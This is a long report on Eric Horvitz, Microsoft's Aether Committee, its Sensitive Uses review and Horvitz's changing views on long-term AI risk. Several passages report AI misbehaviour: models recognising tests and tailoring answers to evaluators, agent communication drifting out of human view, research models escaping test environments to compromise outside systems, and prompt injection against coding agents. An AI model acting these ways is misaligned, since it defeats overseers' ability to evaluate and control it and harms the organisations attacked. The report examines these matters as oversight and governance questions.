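# Eric Horvitz and Microsoft's Aether Committee: public role and views on AI

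## Who Eric Horvitz is and how the Aether Committee began

Eric Horvitz is an American computer scientist and the Chief Scientific Officer of Microsoft. He trained as a physician as well as an AI researcher, has worked at Microsoft since 1993, and has spoken in public since 2008 about what AI might do to society over the long run. Inside the company he chairs the Aether Committee, a group of employees from research, engineering, ethics, law and policy who advise Microsoft's leaders on responsible AI. (The name is an acronym for "AI and ethics in engineering and research".)

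Many companies say they practice "responsible AI", the industry's usual phrase for trying to build and sell AI systems without harming people. Critics doubt that a committee can restrain the company that created and funds it when money is at stake. Aether is a good test case because its chair, Horvitz, was publicly raising concerns about AI well before the current boom. But nearly everything the public knows about the committee, including its early history, comes from Horvitz or Microsoft, which makes it harder to assess.

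### Research and career

Horvitz earned a Ph.D. at Stanford in 1991 and an M.D. there in 1994, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). He had already joined Microsoft when he received the M.D.

Horvitz's doctoral thesis, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, deals with how to decide well when there is too little time to think. In the textbook account, a rational decision-maker works out how likely each outcome is under each possible action, weights the outcomes by how good or bad they would be, and picks the action with the highest total (its "expected utility"). But these calculations take time, and delay can make the outcome worse. A doctor with a patient in shock can't work through every possible diagnosis before acting. Horvitz treated how long to think as another decision. Another second of computation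 is worthwhile if the expected improvement to the decision outweighs the harm from the delay, and otherwise it is better to act immediately.

A computer that works this way needs procedures that have a usable answer ready at any moment and keep improving it as they run. Computer scientists call these "anytime algorithms", and Horvitz helped introduce them. He later used the same probabilistic tools to work out when a program should act by itself, when it is worth interrupting the user, and when the program should hand the problem to a person. In its current biography of Horvitz, Microsoft credits this research and his collaborations with producing working systems in healthcare, transportation, ecommerce, operating systems and aerospace.

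Designers could explain how all of this AI worked. A typical tool was the Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which each node and link has a stated meaning. Horvitz told Rana el Kaliouby, the host of Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI*, that in those years "we kind of understood everything about what we were doing". That changed with neural networks, which learn from data and whose inner workings are much harder to understand. Horvitz says that he and many colleagues are surprised by how powerful these networks have become, and that researchers are now "mystified" by them in ways he finds exciting.

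Horvitz began at Microsoft as a researcher and rose to direct Microsoft Research's labs in Redmond, New York, Montreal, Bangalore, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Cambridge (England). From 2007 to 2009 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and in that role he convened the Asilomar panel on the long-term future of AI.

### The 2020 appointment

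In March 2020 Microsoft named Horvitz its first Chief Scientific Officer. The company created the post for him, as Business Insider India's *Microsoft adds a chief scientific officer to its upper leadership* (2020) reported. Microsoft announced that he would "provide cross-company leadership on advances and trends on scientific matters" and on questions involving technology, people and society. According to Engadget's *Microsoft appoints its first-ever chief scientific officer* (2020), his team would also advise the company on its scientific direction and priorities, start new initiatives and judge where it should invest in science and technology.

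Horvitz wrote on LinkedIn that the new office would work on biology, medical informatics, physics, sustainability, economics and the social and behavioral sciences, and that he expected to put a lot of effort into AI principles and applications. He also wrote, in a passage GeekWire quoted, that he hoped to relate the company's near-term plans to trends and "potential surprises" on the horizon.

Horvitz got the job in a reshuffle after Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI and Research group, left in February. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, took over Shum's duties, and Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's healthcare business, took over Microsoft Research from Horvitz. Horvitz thus moved from running the labs to a company-wide role. Apart from starting new initiatives, the duties Microsoft announced were mostly advisory, and none gave him control of a product.

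### Public roles

Horvitz has held many posts outside Microsoft as well. The main ones, by date:

- 2007–2009: president of the AAAI
- 2008–2009: convener and co-chair of the Asilomar panel
- 2014: initiator of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-running project at Stanford
- 2016: co-founder of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies set up, and later chair of its board
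- 2018–2021: commissioner on the National Security Commission on AI, by appointment of Congress
- 2022: member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology at the time of a lecture that June, according to TU Wien's *Eric Horvitz*; the membership has since ended
- February 2026: director of a nonprofit that wants schools to teach decision-making, the Alliance for Decision Education (2026)

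He also sits on a working group on AI at the National Institutes of Health, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Eric Horvitz, MD, PhD*, and on the advisory boards of the Allen Institute for AI and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

### How Aether began

Horvitz says that in 2016 he went to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, and told him that "we need to start thinking about the implications of building systems" that would move into areas where only people had made the decisions until then. He says the two of them then set up a committee.

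The reason seems to fit Horvitz, who had spent decades studying which decisions to leave to machines, because Microsoft was about to sell machines that would make a great many decisions. The worry is also more practical than those the Asilomar panel took up seven years earlier, which included people losing control of AI altogether.

Davenport (2019), in *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*, traces Microsoft's interest in AI ethics to that same year, when chief executive Satya Nadella raised the subject at a developer conference and then published an article about it. Nadella wanted AI to add to people's abilities and to be trustworthy.

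Nadella described the committee to the whole company on March 29, 2018, in a message Microsoft published as *Satya Nadella email to employees* (2018). Most of the message covers a reorganization of the engineering teams and the departure of the head of Windows. Nadella discusses Aether in part of one paragraph near the end. He wrote that it brought together senior leaders from across Microsoft to work on the "proactive formulation of internal policies" and on how to respond responsibly to specific issues. He also wrote that it would "ensure" that the company's work on AI was grounded in Microsoft's values and benefited society at large, a strong verb for a committee that Microsoft elsewhere describes as giving advice.

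In the email, Nadella also credited a different pair of founders, "Harry and Brad" (Shum and Smith), and did not mention Horvitz. Four years later, Horvitz put the same passage on a slide for a lecture in Vienna's Digital Humanism series and replaced the two names with "[we]" (Horvitz 2022, *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*). The brackets properly marked the change, but the audience could not have told from the slide whose names he had removed.

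The two versions probably fit together. Shum ran Microsoft Research, so a proposal from Horvitz would presumably have needed Shum's support as well as Smith's, and a chief executive writing to all staff might name only the most senior people. Horvitz was also credited as a founder before Shum left in 2020, since Davenport named Horvitz and Smith as the founders in 2019. Still, the claims that the idea was Horvitz's and that he took it to Smith rest on Horvitz's own word.

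Sources also differ slightly on the date. The *Aether Committee* page on Eric Horvitz's website says he and Smith founded the committee in 2016, and Microsoft's 2020 document *Our approach to responsible AI* gives the same year. Davenport writes that they formed it in 2017, and a later Microsoft account of its work on responsible AI says the company "launched" Aether that year. Horvitz's page also describes 2017 as the committee's first year, which explains most of the discrepancy. The founders agreed on the committee in 2016, and it began work in 2017.

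As far as the public record shows, Horvitz still chairs Aether. The most recent dated confirmation is the Alliance for Decision Education's announcement of February 18, 2026, which says he "founded and chairs" the committee. (The dateline inside the announcement says 2025, which appears to be an error.) The phrase matches Microsoft's own biography of him almost word for word, so it was probably copied from there and is weak independent evidence. He was still Chief Scientific Officer on June 4, 2026, when Microsoft published a post on biosecurity under his name and title. Sources differ on whether he chaired Aether alone in its early years. Engadget described him as co-chair in March 2020 without naming the other co-chair, while his website describes him as the chair and mentions nobody else in the role.

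### The six principles

Horvitz says that one of the first things the committee did was come up with a set of principles. Microsoft says it already had a first set in 2016, before Aether's first working year, and that these grew into the present six in *The Future Computed*, a book it published in 2018. Aether helped develop and refine the principles.

Microsoft gives short versions of the six in a training course for developers, and Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* adds some detail. In outline:

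- Fairness: AI systems should treat all people fairly, which includes serving different groups equally well and keeping stereotypes to a minimum.
- Reliability and safety: systems should work as their designers intended and should not cause harm.
- Privacy and security: systems should be secure and respect people's privacy, and should not leak the data that went into building them.
- Inclusiveness: systems should empower everyone, and Horvitz's 2022 slides put accessible design under this heading.
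- Transparency: people should be able to understand the systems, and (again from the slides) should know when they are dealing with an AI.
- Accountability: people should answer for what AI systems do.

It's hard to imagine anyone objecting to these principles, partly because they are so general. They can also conflict. A bank that fully explains why its software turned down a loan may have to reveal something about other customers' data, and the list doesn't rank transparency against privacy. Somebody has to decide such cases and make sure the product team follows the decision.

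### Advising and enforcing

An advisory committee studies a question and recommends an answer, which executives can reject, while an office with enforcement power can write rules that product teams must follow and delay a product that breaks them.

Under Microsoft's 2020 document, Aether advises senior leaders, while the Office of Responsible AI, which Aether had helped form the year before, sets company-wide rules.

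In Aether's first years, before that office existed, the line was less clear. Horvitz told a conference on AI ethics in Pittsburgh in April 2018, "I'm happy to say that this committee has teeth" (Boyle, 2018, *Microsoft is cutting off some sales over AI ethics*). He said that worries about the abuse of AI had led Microsoft to cut off some customers. An advisory committee can have that effect only while the people who control the sales choose to listen to it.

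Even people who know Horvitz well can misunderstand his role. El Kaliouby, who had worked with him through the Partnership on AI, told him on the podcast that he headed a "safety board" and approved Microsoft's AI products. Horvitz answered that he chairs Aether, but neither accepted nor corrected the claim that he approved products. He then described the company's reviews of sensitive AI applications, saying that the reviewers would sometimes stop a project and at other times change it or give guidance. A moment later he described the same work as making recommendations, which leaves it unclear who made the final decision.

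## How Horvitz's view of AI's long-term risks developed

Eight years before Horvitz went to Brad Smith about a committee, he asked a group of AI researchers whether their field might one day become dangerous. They were mostly reassuring. Since then, Horvitz has come to sound more worried and AI has become far more capable. The record only partly supports the idea that advances in the technology changed his mind, because his own opinion in 2009 is hard to find.

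### The Asilomar panel

Horvitz commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of the AAAI. AI was then starting to be used in the real world, he recalled in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), and he thought researchers had a responsibility to understand how it might affect society.

The panel also had to address public anxiety about AI. In its instructions to the panel, AAAI mentions films about runaway machines, along with two more serious writers: the statistician I. J. Good, who raised the prospect of an "intelligence explosion", and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected a "singularity". Good argued that people use their intelligence to design machines, so a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a better machine than they could. That machine could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind.

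AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The others included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. All the panelists were prominent AI researchers who knew the technology well but were also judging their own life's work. They talked by email and phone for several months before meeting at Asilomar on February 21–22, 2009.

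Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their August interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, and partly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They didn't want readers to take the parallel too far. The biologists had met during a moratorium on very fast-moving research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful" progress that its scientists found a bit disappointing.

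One of the panel's three subgroups, led by David McAllester, examined the fears about pace and control. Its members were skeptical overall that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify everything a complex computer system might do. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on the likelihood of its different versions.

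According to AAAI's list, Milind Tambe's subgroup was to study "potentially disruptive advances" and their timing. By the interim report, its subject had become "shorter-term challenges", and Horvitz and Selman give no dates for any disruptive advance. The members recommended work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on smooth handovers between automated systems and people. They also worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to study individuals at length and then secretly act against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case at the time.

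David Waltz's subgroup discussed law and ethics, such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm. It also discussed machines that seem to care about people but have no feelings, which probably seemed an unusual concern in 2009.

McAllester's subgroup also recommended telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. That advice looks poor in hindsight. Some of the panelists had just asked for a definition of the main radical outcome and for research into how likely it was, so scientists had little basis for reassuring the public.

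All of these were the panel's views. Horvitz and Selman summarized them without including votes or naming who held which opinion, and they didn't set out their own positions separately. Horvitz may have been more worried than the average member, or less.

The final report seems never to have appeared. Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that it was still to come and that they wanted it to be as crisp and readable as the biologists' 1975 report. AAAI's page on the panel still has only the chairs' report, slides from a 2009 briefing and a link to a New York Times article. AAAI did finish a similar project later. According to Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, a panel of 24 researchers chaired by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, published 17 chapters in March 2025, including one on artificial general intelligence. The panel also drew on a survey of 475 people in the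 field.

### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz concluded that the panel's questions were too large for one study. He proposed a program to keep studying them for a century, the One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100). Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014, according to AI100. The program's endowment is meant to keep it going for as long as Stanford exists. This is a sensible response to what went wrong in 2009. A panel can judge only the technology it can see, so having a new panel answer the same questions every five years should keep a mistake from standing for long.

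A standing committee of AI experts and social scientists frames the questions and recruits each panel, and the panel writes the report. The reports, like the Asilomar findings, are therefore not statements of Horvitz's opinions. The people involved overlap considerably, though. Sheila McIlraith, who chairs the standing committee, and Peter Stone, a former chair and the first author of the 2016 report, both served on the 2009 panel.

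The 2016 and 2021 reports focused mainly on the present. Stone and the other members of the 2016 panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. According to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils*, the 2021 panel thought the field had reached a turning point, which it described in terms of AI's everyday uses and the ways people were abusing it.

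The third report came out on November 10, 2026, from a 12-person panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main findings, one of which is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The panel gives no probabilities for this finding and adds in the same sentence that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. The finding is still a large change for a project that descends directly from Asilomar, since McAllester's subgroup had traced those same fears to novels and films in 2009.

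Wooldridge's panel also admits that few people foresaw how AI would develop over the past five years. When Wooldridge presented the report at Stanford on November 18, one topic was why what the event notice called "the field's own insiders" had underestimated how far AI would get simply by using more data and computing power (Stanford HAI, *AI100* (2026)). This casts some doubt on the reassurance from the 2009 panel, which consisted of insiders and offered their comfort as a reason for the public to be comfortable too.

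### What Horvitz has written himself

In a July 2017 editorial, Horvitz described the fear of superintelligence as an echo of very old stories, much as the panel had, but he didn't call the danger unlikely. He wanted people who disagreed about it to talk to each other, spell out how things might go wrong, and bring in engineers who knew about software verification and fail-safe design. Most of the editorial dealt with nearer-term problems, including biased data in medicine and criminal justice, surveillance, manipulation, military uses and lost jobs.

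The next big change in Horvitz's writing came after GPT-4. He saw an early version of OpenAI's model in August 2022, months before its release, and thought its abilities were important enough that he got permission to show the confidential model to experts in other fields. He and his colleagues wrote a paper about it, and he told Masters of Scale that readers can almost see "the electricity and the surprise we had".

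In April 2024 he published *Now, Later, and Lasting*, a list of recommendations, with Stone, McIlraith and Vincent Conitzer, who then chaired AI100's standing committee. Most of the recommendations cover topics such as basic research, jobs, disinformation, the health of universities and diplomacy with all countries, including authoritarian ones. The ninth is about slow psychological effects, such as dependence on AI companions, which Waltz's subgroup had come close to predicting. The tenth is about catastrophe. The four want researchers to prioritize studying catastrophic outcomes, including engineered pathogens and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems", and they want laws to keep powerful systems off the market until they meet standards of due diligence.

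Three of those four people had sat on the panel that proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They haven't strictly contradicted themselves, because in the decision theory that Horvitz spent his early career on, a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a likely but minor one. Someone can therefore think a catastrophe improbable and still put it near the top of the research agenda. But the advice changed a lot between 2009, when the panel wanted to move public attention away from radical outcomes and toward "actionable, shorter-term challenges", and 2024, when Horvitz and his co-authors called both kinds of problem critically important.

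Horvitz gives less attention to loss of control when he writes or speaks alone. His June 2024 essay, *A Moment in Time for AI*, lists five areas of recognized risk: information and media integrity, biosecurity, fairness, safety and reliability, and privacy and security. Loss of control is not among them. As a scientist, he is bothered most that researchers now have to study neural networks from the outside, roughly as biologists study nervous systems, without a theory of why the networks work. He hoped such a theory would take shape over the following decade.

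He gave a shorter list on the podcast, naming two concerns when asked for his top one. The conversation seems to date from 2024, because he mentions a paper on scientific integrity that "came out in May", and PNAS published it in May 2024. One concern was disinformation, in which he includes fake images and sound as well as AI's ability to compose persuasive stories and whole campaigns. He said his grandchildren's generation might live in a "post epistemic world", where people can't work out what is true. This worry led his team to propose a way of certifying where a picture or recording came from. The other concern was that malicious people could use AI to design toxins or more dangerous pathogens.

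That second worry is closely tied to his greatest hope. In the same conversation, Horvitz predicted that AI's biggest effect in our lifetimes would be on the biosciences, because it lets scientists design molecules that block disease. The same tool can probably help someone design a harmful molecule, so the danger is hard to remove without losing some of the benefit. He described both worries as short- to mid-term.

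### The 2026 editorial

In June 2026 Horvitz returned to AI's long-term risks in a *Science* editorial written with Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they argue that people are losing their understanding of AI while AI is getting better at understanding people. They want people to keep enough insight to oversee these systems, which doesn't require understanding every parameter in a model. They think even partial understanding is useful if it reveals a problem early.

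Horvitz and West see three trends working against this. One is that AI now helps build AI. Suppose a model adjusts the way its successor learns, and the successor does better on every test. The engineers can see the higher scores, but they may not know what produced them, and after several rounds they know even less. Horvitz and West call this "operational opacity". They propose that any system that helps with its own development should also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine.

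AI agents also increasingly interact with one another. Their messages could drift so far from human language and reasoning that people can't follow what a network of agents is doing, even when it works well ("interactional opacity"). Horvitz and West want researchers to study such networks closely and to encourage forms of communication that people can still read.

The last is the spread of agents that stay with a person for a long time. An assistant that works with someone every day can build a detailed picture of that person's habits and preferences, and of what Horvitz and West call "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging". The person learns nothing comparable about the assistant. The asymmetry matters most in practice here, because whoever controls the assistant would have an unusually good tool for persuasion. This is the same worry as with disinformation,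 except that the persuasion is aimed at one person at a time.

They also warn that models may recognize when they are being tested and give the answers their evaluators expect, so they want evaluators to add tests that look more like real use. The same behavior would weaken their first remedy, because a model that can tailor its test answers can also tailor its explanation of how it improved its successor. People would need an independent way to check that explanation, and finding one would require the kind of verification research the panel asked for in 2009.

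A more ordinary obstacle is that much of what people don't know about advanced AI is information that companies have and outsiders can't get, including test results for unreleased models. Holz makes this point in *Who checks what AI can do?*, also published in *Science* in 2026. In 2024, Horvitz and his co-authors had asked the largest developers to share more. Better explanations from the models will help the public only if companies pass them on.

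Horvitz and West suggest that people might lose control of AI as they "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". There would be no Hollywood-style rebellion and no single moment when anyone could object.

### Critics on both sides

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks leading figures in the field have played down the danger. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he attacks a line in AI100's 2016 report saying that superhuman robots are probably not even possible. He compares this to eminent cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. AI researchers have spent decades trying to build machines as intelligent as people, he argues, so they can't reasonably answer questions about the consequences by saying they expect to fail.

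The same objection applies even more strongly to the 2009 panel because of its timing. If advanced AI turns out to be dangerous, making it safe could take decades, and early reassurance delays that work past the years when it would have been easiest to start. In the panel's defense, it did call for some of the right research, and it had nothing resembling a modern AI system to study.

Other critics think Horvitz has moved in the wrong direction since. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued in a 2023 statement that AI is already causing harm, and that the harm comes from the people and companies that deploy it. A person who loses a loan or a job because of a faulty system needs help now, and legislators have time to pass only a limited number of laws. Talk of a future superintelligence also tends to put the blame on the machine, which benefits the company that sold it. Mittelstadt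 and Wachter (2026), writing from Oxford in *Expert Comment*, say that AI companies now warn of existential risks from their own products, and that the public is paying for this and should demand more than promises of economic growth.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that utopians and doomsayers both mistakenly treat AI as something like a separate species. They compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which transformed society.

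Horvitz's answer, that both the near-term and the long-term problems are critical, is reasonable but doesn't address the complaint that attention is scarce. It works best for research that helps with both, such as a method for verifying what a complex system will do, which would help loan applicants assessed by AI as well as people afraid of runaway AI. Screening for engineered pathogens doesn't help loan applicants, so someone has to choose how much attention each problem gets.

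### Was the 2009 panel wrong?

Advances in the technology seem to explain most of the change in Horvitz's view since 2009. The panel was reassured largely by slow progress, which has since sped up. Horvitz also lost a working understanding of how his own systems reached their answers, which most outsiders never had. But technology can't explain all of the change. The panel could have said that it didn't know how likely an intelligence explosion was, but it chose to recommend reassurance. Horvitz has given no such reassurance in his later writing. He hasn't published a probability either, so nobody can measure how far his judgment has moved.

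The panel's warning about malicious use has held up well. AI100's 2026 panel calls cybersecurity a major area of risk for the abuse of AI. The earlier panel's skepticism about an intelligence explosion is harder to judge. Horvitz and Selman described the idea in 2009 as computers that "one day begin designing computers that are more intelligent than themselves". In 2026 Horvitz and West wrote that AI systems "are now designed and refined by AI systems through recursive cycles". The first step toward an intelligence explosion, which the earlier panel treated as speculation, has happened at least in part.

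METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the best model at about an hour and found that this figure had been doubling about every seven months. Newer models are well above an hour. In METR's RE-Bench tests of AI research engineering, published in 2024, AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours, but the experts pulled ahead when they had longer.

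These results are evidence that AI can do a fair amount of AI research. They don't show that an explosion has begun, because that would require each advance to make the next one come sooner. Suppose a better model doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, it will arrive sooner and progress will accelerate. If it takes more than twice as much, progress will slow down even with AI doing the work. We can't tell from steady doubling which of these is happening, or whether people are just spending more money on chips.

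METR's tasks also have answers that someone can check, unlike much research. Chips and data could also slow AI progress. AI100's 2026 panel thinks that growth through scale alone is running short of good new data and affordable computing power. But the panel expects better algorithms to matter more, and AI might be good at finding them.

Loss of control is a separate matter, since a system's capability does not determine whether it stays under human control. The best evidence on this comes from incidents Holz describes, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got beyond their intended test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. The 2009 panel doubted that people would lose control on a large scale, and these incidents fall well short of that, but they are the kind of unexpected behavior the panel wanted researchers to learn how to rule out.

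## What Horvitz says Aether is for, and how it works

Aether gave Horvitz a group of experts who could examine a particular Microsoft product before the public used it and tell the company's leaders what might go wrong. This was more practical than the Asilomar panel, which could only recommend research for others to do.

Eric Horvitz's website has the fullest account of how Aether works. The committee recommends policies and practices for building and releasing AI responsibly, and advises senior leaders, the Office of Responsible AI and the engineering teams.

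There is a good case for this arrangement. A team building a speech product knows a lot about speech but probably not much about fraud or discrimination law, and it has a release date to meet. Advisers from elsewhere in the company can fill in what the team doesn't know. They can also see the product while it is still secret, which most outside critics can't, and its features are much easier to change or remove then than after millions of people depend on them. Because the committee reports to senior leaders, a product team can't ignore a serious problem and hope that nobody above notices.

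### The committee and its working groups

Aether has a main committee and working groups, each co-chaired by experts in its area. The working groups investigate new problems, develop a position on them, build tools and give product teams detailed guidance.

In his 2022 lecture, Horvitz listed some of the tools available to Microsoft's developers, including Fairlearn, which helps them find and reduce bias in a model. Tools like this matter because "treat all people fairly" doesn't specify what to measure. A model can be right 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time for a small minority, and its developers won't notice unless they measure its accuracy for that minority separately.

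The most influential working group was probably the one on sensitive uses, which designed the process that Microsoft still uses to examine risky applications.

### The Sensitive Uses review

In 2017 this group proposed three criteria for deciding which AI applications needed special scrutiny. An application counts as sensitive if its use or misuse could:

1. cause someone significant physical or psychological injury
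2. seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, education, work, healthcare, housing or insurance
3. restrict people's human rights, including privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and freedom from discrimination

Horvitz told Masters of Scale that he pictures these harms as "rings around a human being". The innermost ring is harm to the person's body or mind, the next is harm to their prospects, and the outermost is harm to society and civil liberties.

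The word "misuse" includes uses a team didn't intend, so it can't avoid review by saying it never meant anyone to use its product for stalking.

The wording on likelihood has also changed. In his 2022 slides, Horvitz asks whether a system "could" cause these harms, while on his website he asks whether there is a "significant probability" that it will. A biology tool with a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start an epidemic would clearly qualify under the first wording but might not under the second, however large the possible loss. Reviewers would presumably catch such an obvious case either way. Still, the two versions differ on this point, although Horvitz describes the definition as "remarkably stable".

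The rings also cover some of his worries better than others. A fake video that misleads a whole country may not injure any identifiable person, so reviewers would have to review it under a right such as freedom of opinion. Loss of control over an AI system isn't on the list. Microsoft now deals with that danger mainly through its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy on its most advanced models that it first published in February 2025.

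If an application meets any of the criteria, the team has to send it for review before release. A committee with several kinds of expertise then studies the case in depth, compares it with earlier ones and writes guidance for the team and for the company. It can also hold the product back. (Horvitz's website calls this "potential gating".)

Reviewers use earlier cases much as courts use precedent. If they made one customer accept limits on a face-matching system, the next customer with a similar plan should expect similar limits, and a salesperson can't get looser ones by finding a more lenient reviewer. Horvitz says Microsoft keeps a library of its cases. Unlike courts, though, Microsoft doesn't publish most of its decisions, so outsiders can't check whether it treats similar cases alike.

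While Aether ran the process, the working group took new and difficult cases to the main committee, which discussed and refined the proposed answer. If a question remained open, the committee gave Microsoft's senior leadership a summary, often with several options and their trade-offs. The hardest decisions therefore seem to have gone to executives, who also had to consider the company's sales.

### A worked case: Copilot Health

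Microsoft rarely describes individual reviews, but its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives a fairly detailed account of a recent review of Copilot Health. The product lets people ask an AI about their health and give it their medical records and data from wearable devices. The Office of Responsible AI, which had taken over the review process by then, worked on the review with the product team.

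Microsoft says only that the review was needed because health information is sensitive, but the criteria are easy to apply. The first clearly fits, because bad medical advice can injure people. In Microsoft's example, someone asks about calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. Together, the two could point to a blood clot, which can be fatal. The second fits less well, since Copilot Health gives information and doesn't decide who gets treatment. The third fits because the product handles medical records, which involve the right to privacy.

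Microsoft describes two risks from the review. The AI might rely on poor sources, and it might answer without asking for important facts the user had left out. The team addressed the first risk by using a published method for identifying credible health sources and adding answers written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. It addressed the second by designing the product to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, evaluated the product. Microsoft released it to a limited group of American adults in May 2026.

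These measures are sensible and match the risks. But Microsoft doesn't publish the clinicians' results, so readers can't tell how often Copilot Health still gets the calf-pain question wrong. It also doesn't explain what the reviewers demanded that the health team wouldn't have done anyway, so readers can't judge whether the review made a difference.

A second case suggests that reviewers apply the criteria loosely. Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. Microsoft says it qualified for review because of its "agentic capabilities", meaning that it can act by itself, but none of the three criteria mentions those. The link may be indirect. For instance, an agent that assessed individual employees' performance, which Cowork refuses to do, could easily affect someone's job. This flexibility is probably good, because the working group wrote the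 criteria years before anyone could buy such an agent.

### How many cases, and how many refusals

Horvitz says the reviewers have examined hundreds of cases, and Microsoft has declined or limited some customers' business as a result. This matches what he told the Pittsburgh conference in 2018 about cutting off customers. His website doesn't name the customers or give a figure for the lost sales.

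He does give one good example of a limit, on Custom Neural Voice, a Microsoft service that can imitate a voice from a small amount of recorded speech. An Aether study found that this kind of technology made new forms of fraud and impersonation possible, and Microsoft put the service through a Sensitive Uses review. Customers now have to apply for access, explain their intended use and agree to follow Microsoft's principles. The restriction probably costs Microsoft some sales, since a customer in a hurry can go to a less careful supplier.

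Microsoft says its Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, about a quarter of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous systems, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers.

Microsoft doesn't report how many of the 1,900 applications it refused or changed, so the total reflects the reviewers' workload but gives little indication of how strict they are. A count of refusals would be the most useful number Microsoft could add, though it could miss ideas that teams never submitted because they expected a refusal.

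### What moved in 2019

By 2019 Aether was advising on policy and running a mandatory review process for product teams. Running reviews takes permanent staff and clear authority, and a committee of people with other full-time work is badly placed to do it. The new Office of Responsible AI took over the Sensitive Uses review and some of the committee's other functions. Natasha Crampton, who had been Aether's chief counsel, now leads the office.

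The office also wrote the Responsible AI Standard, with help from Aether's experts. The Standard breaks each of Microsoft's six principles into goals, and each goal into things a team must do. Under accountability, for example, a team has to assess a system's likely impact and make sure people can oversee and control it. Microsoft produced the first version in 2019, updated it in 2022 and has recently rebuilt it. The new version has core requirements for every AI model, platform and application, plus extra ones for particular cases, such as AI agents, or chatbots that people may become emotionally attached to.

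This history helps explain why el Kaliouby thought Horvitz approved Microsoft's AI products. She would have been partly right in 2018, when Aether ran a review that could hold products back. By the time of the interview, the office had been running that review for about five years, and Horvitz's written account describes Aether's role as advisory. His podcast answer mixed the two periods, describing stopped projects in the past tense and recommendations in the present. The written account is the better source because it is more careful and consistent with Microsoft's other documents.

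### Studies of new technology

Aether kept responsibility for questions that Microsoft had no rules for yet. It answers them mainly through Laser studies, in which experts from several parts of the company spend weeks or months on one emerging technology. The experts report to senior leaders on what needs fixing soon and what needs longer research.

The best-documented example is the study of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes code for programmers. Aether's experts examined it before release and worried about several things:

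- The assistant might suggest code with security holes. A model that learns from existing code can pick up its mistakes too, and then repeat them to thousands of programmers.
- Criminals might use it to produce malicious software in bulk.
- Programmers might come to trust it too much and stop checking its work.
- It might leak information or produce offensive text.

According to Horvitz, the study led to more than 30 requests, and teams across Microsoft added safety features and watched the product closely for new problems. This is some of the best evidence that Aether has changed a product, although it comes from Aether's chair. Horvitz doesn't list the requests or mention whether the product team turned any down.

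The experts were right to focus on security. Microsoft reported in 2026 that coding agents were a growing target for "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads. An agent that runs commands can do more damage than an assistant that only suggests code, so the risk has grown since Aether's study.

Aether also studied GPT-4 before its release. According to Horvitz's website, both studies gave the product teams guidance months before the public could use the systems. The site has no details on what the GPT-4 study found or what Microsoft changed because of it.

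### Certifying where media come from

In 2019 an Aether team took on the problem of AI-generated images, video and sound. The team concluded that software for detecting fakes would fail. This seems likely in the long run, because anyone making fakes can test them against the detector and keep improving them until they pass.

The team therefore tried to certify real media instead. Horvitz compares the method to a wax seal. A camera or publisher computes a short digital fingerprint of a file and signs it with a secret key. If someone later changes even one pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the viewer's software can show that the file was altered. Honest editors can add a signed record of their changes, which gives the viewer a history of the file.

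A seal like this needs to be readable by more than one company's software. Microsoft first worked with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the New York Times on Project Origin. It then joined Adobe, Arm, Intel, Truepic and the BBC in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which released an open standard in January 2022. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the coalition now includes more than 100 companies, and the wider effort more than 2,000 organizations.

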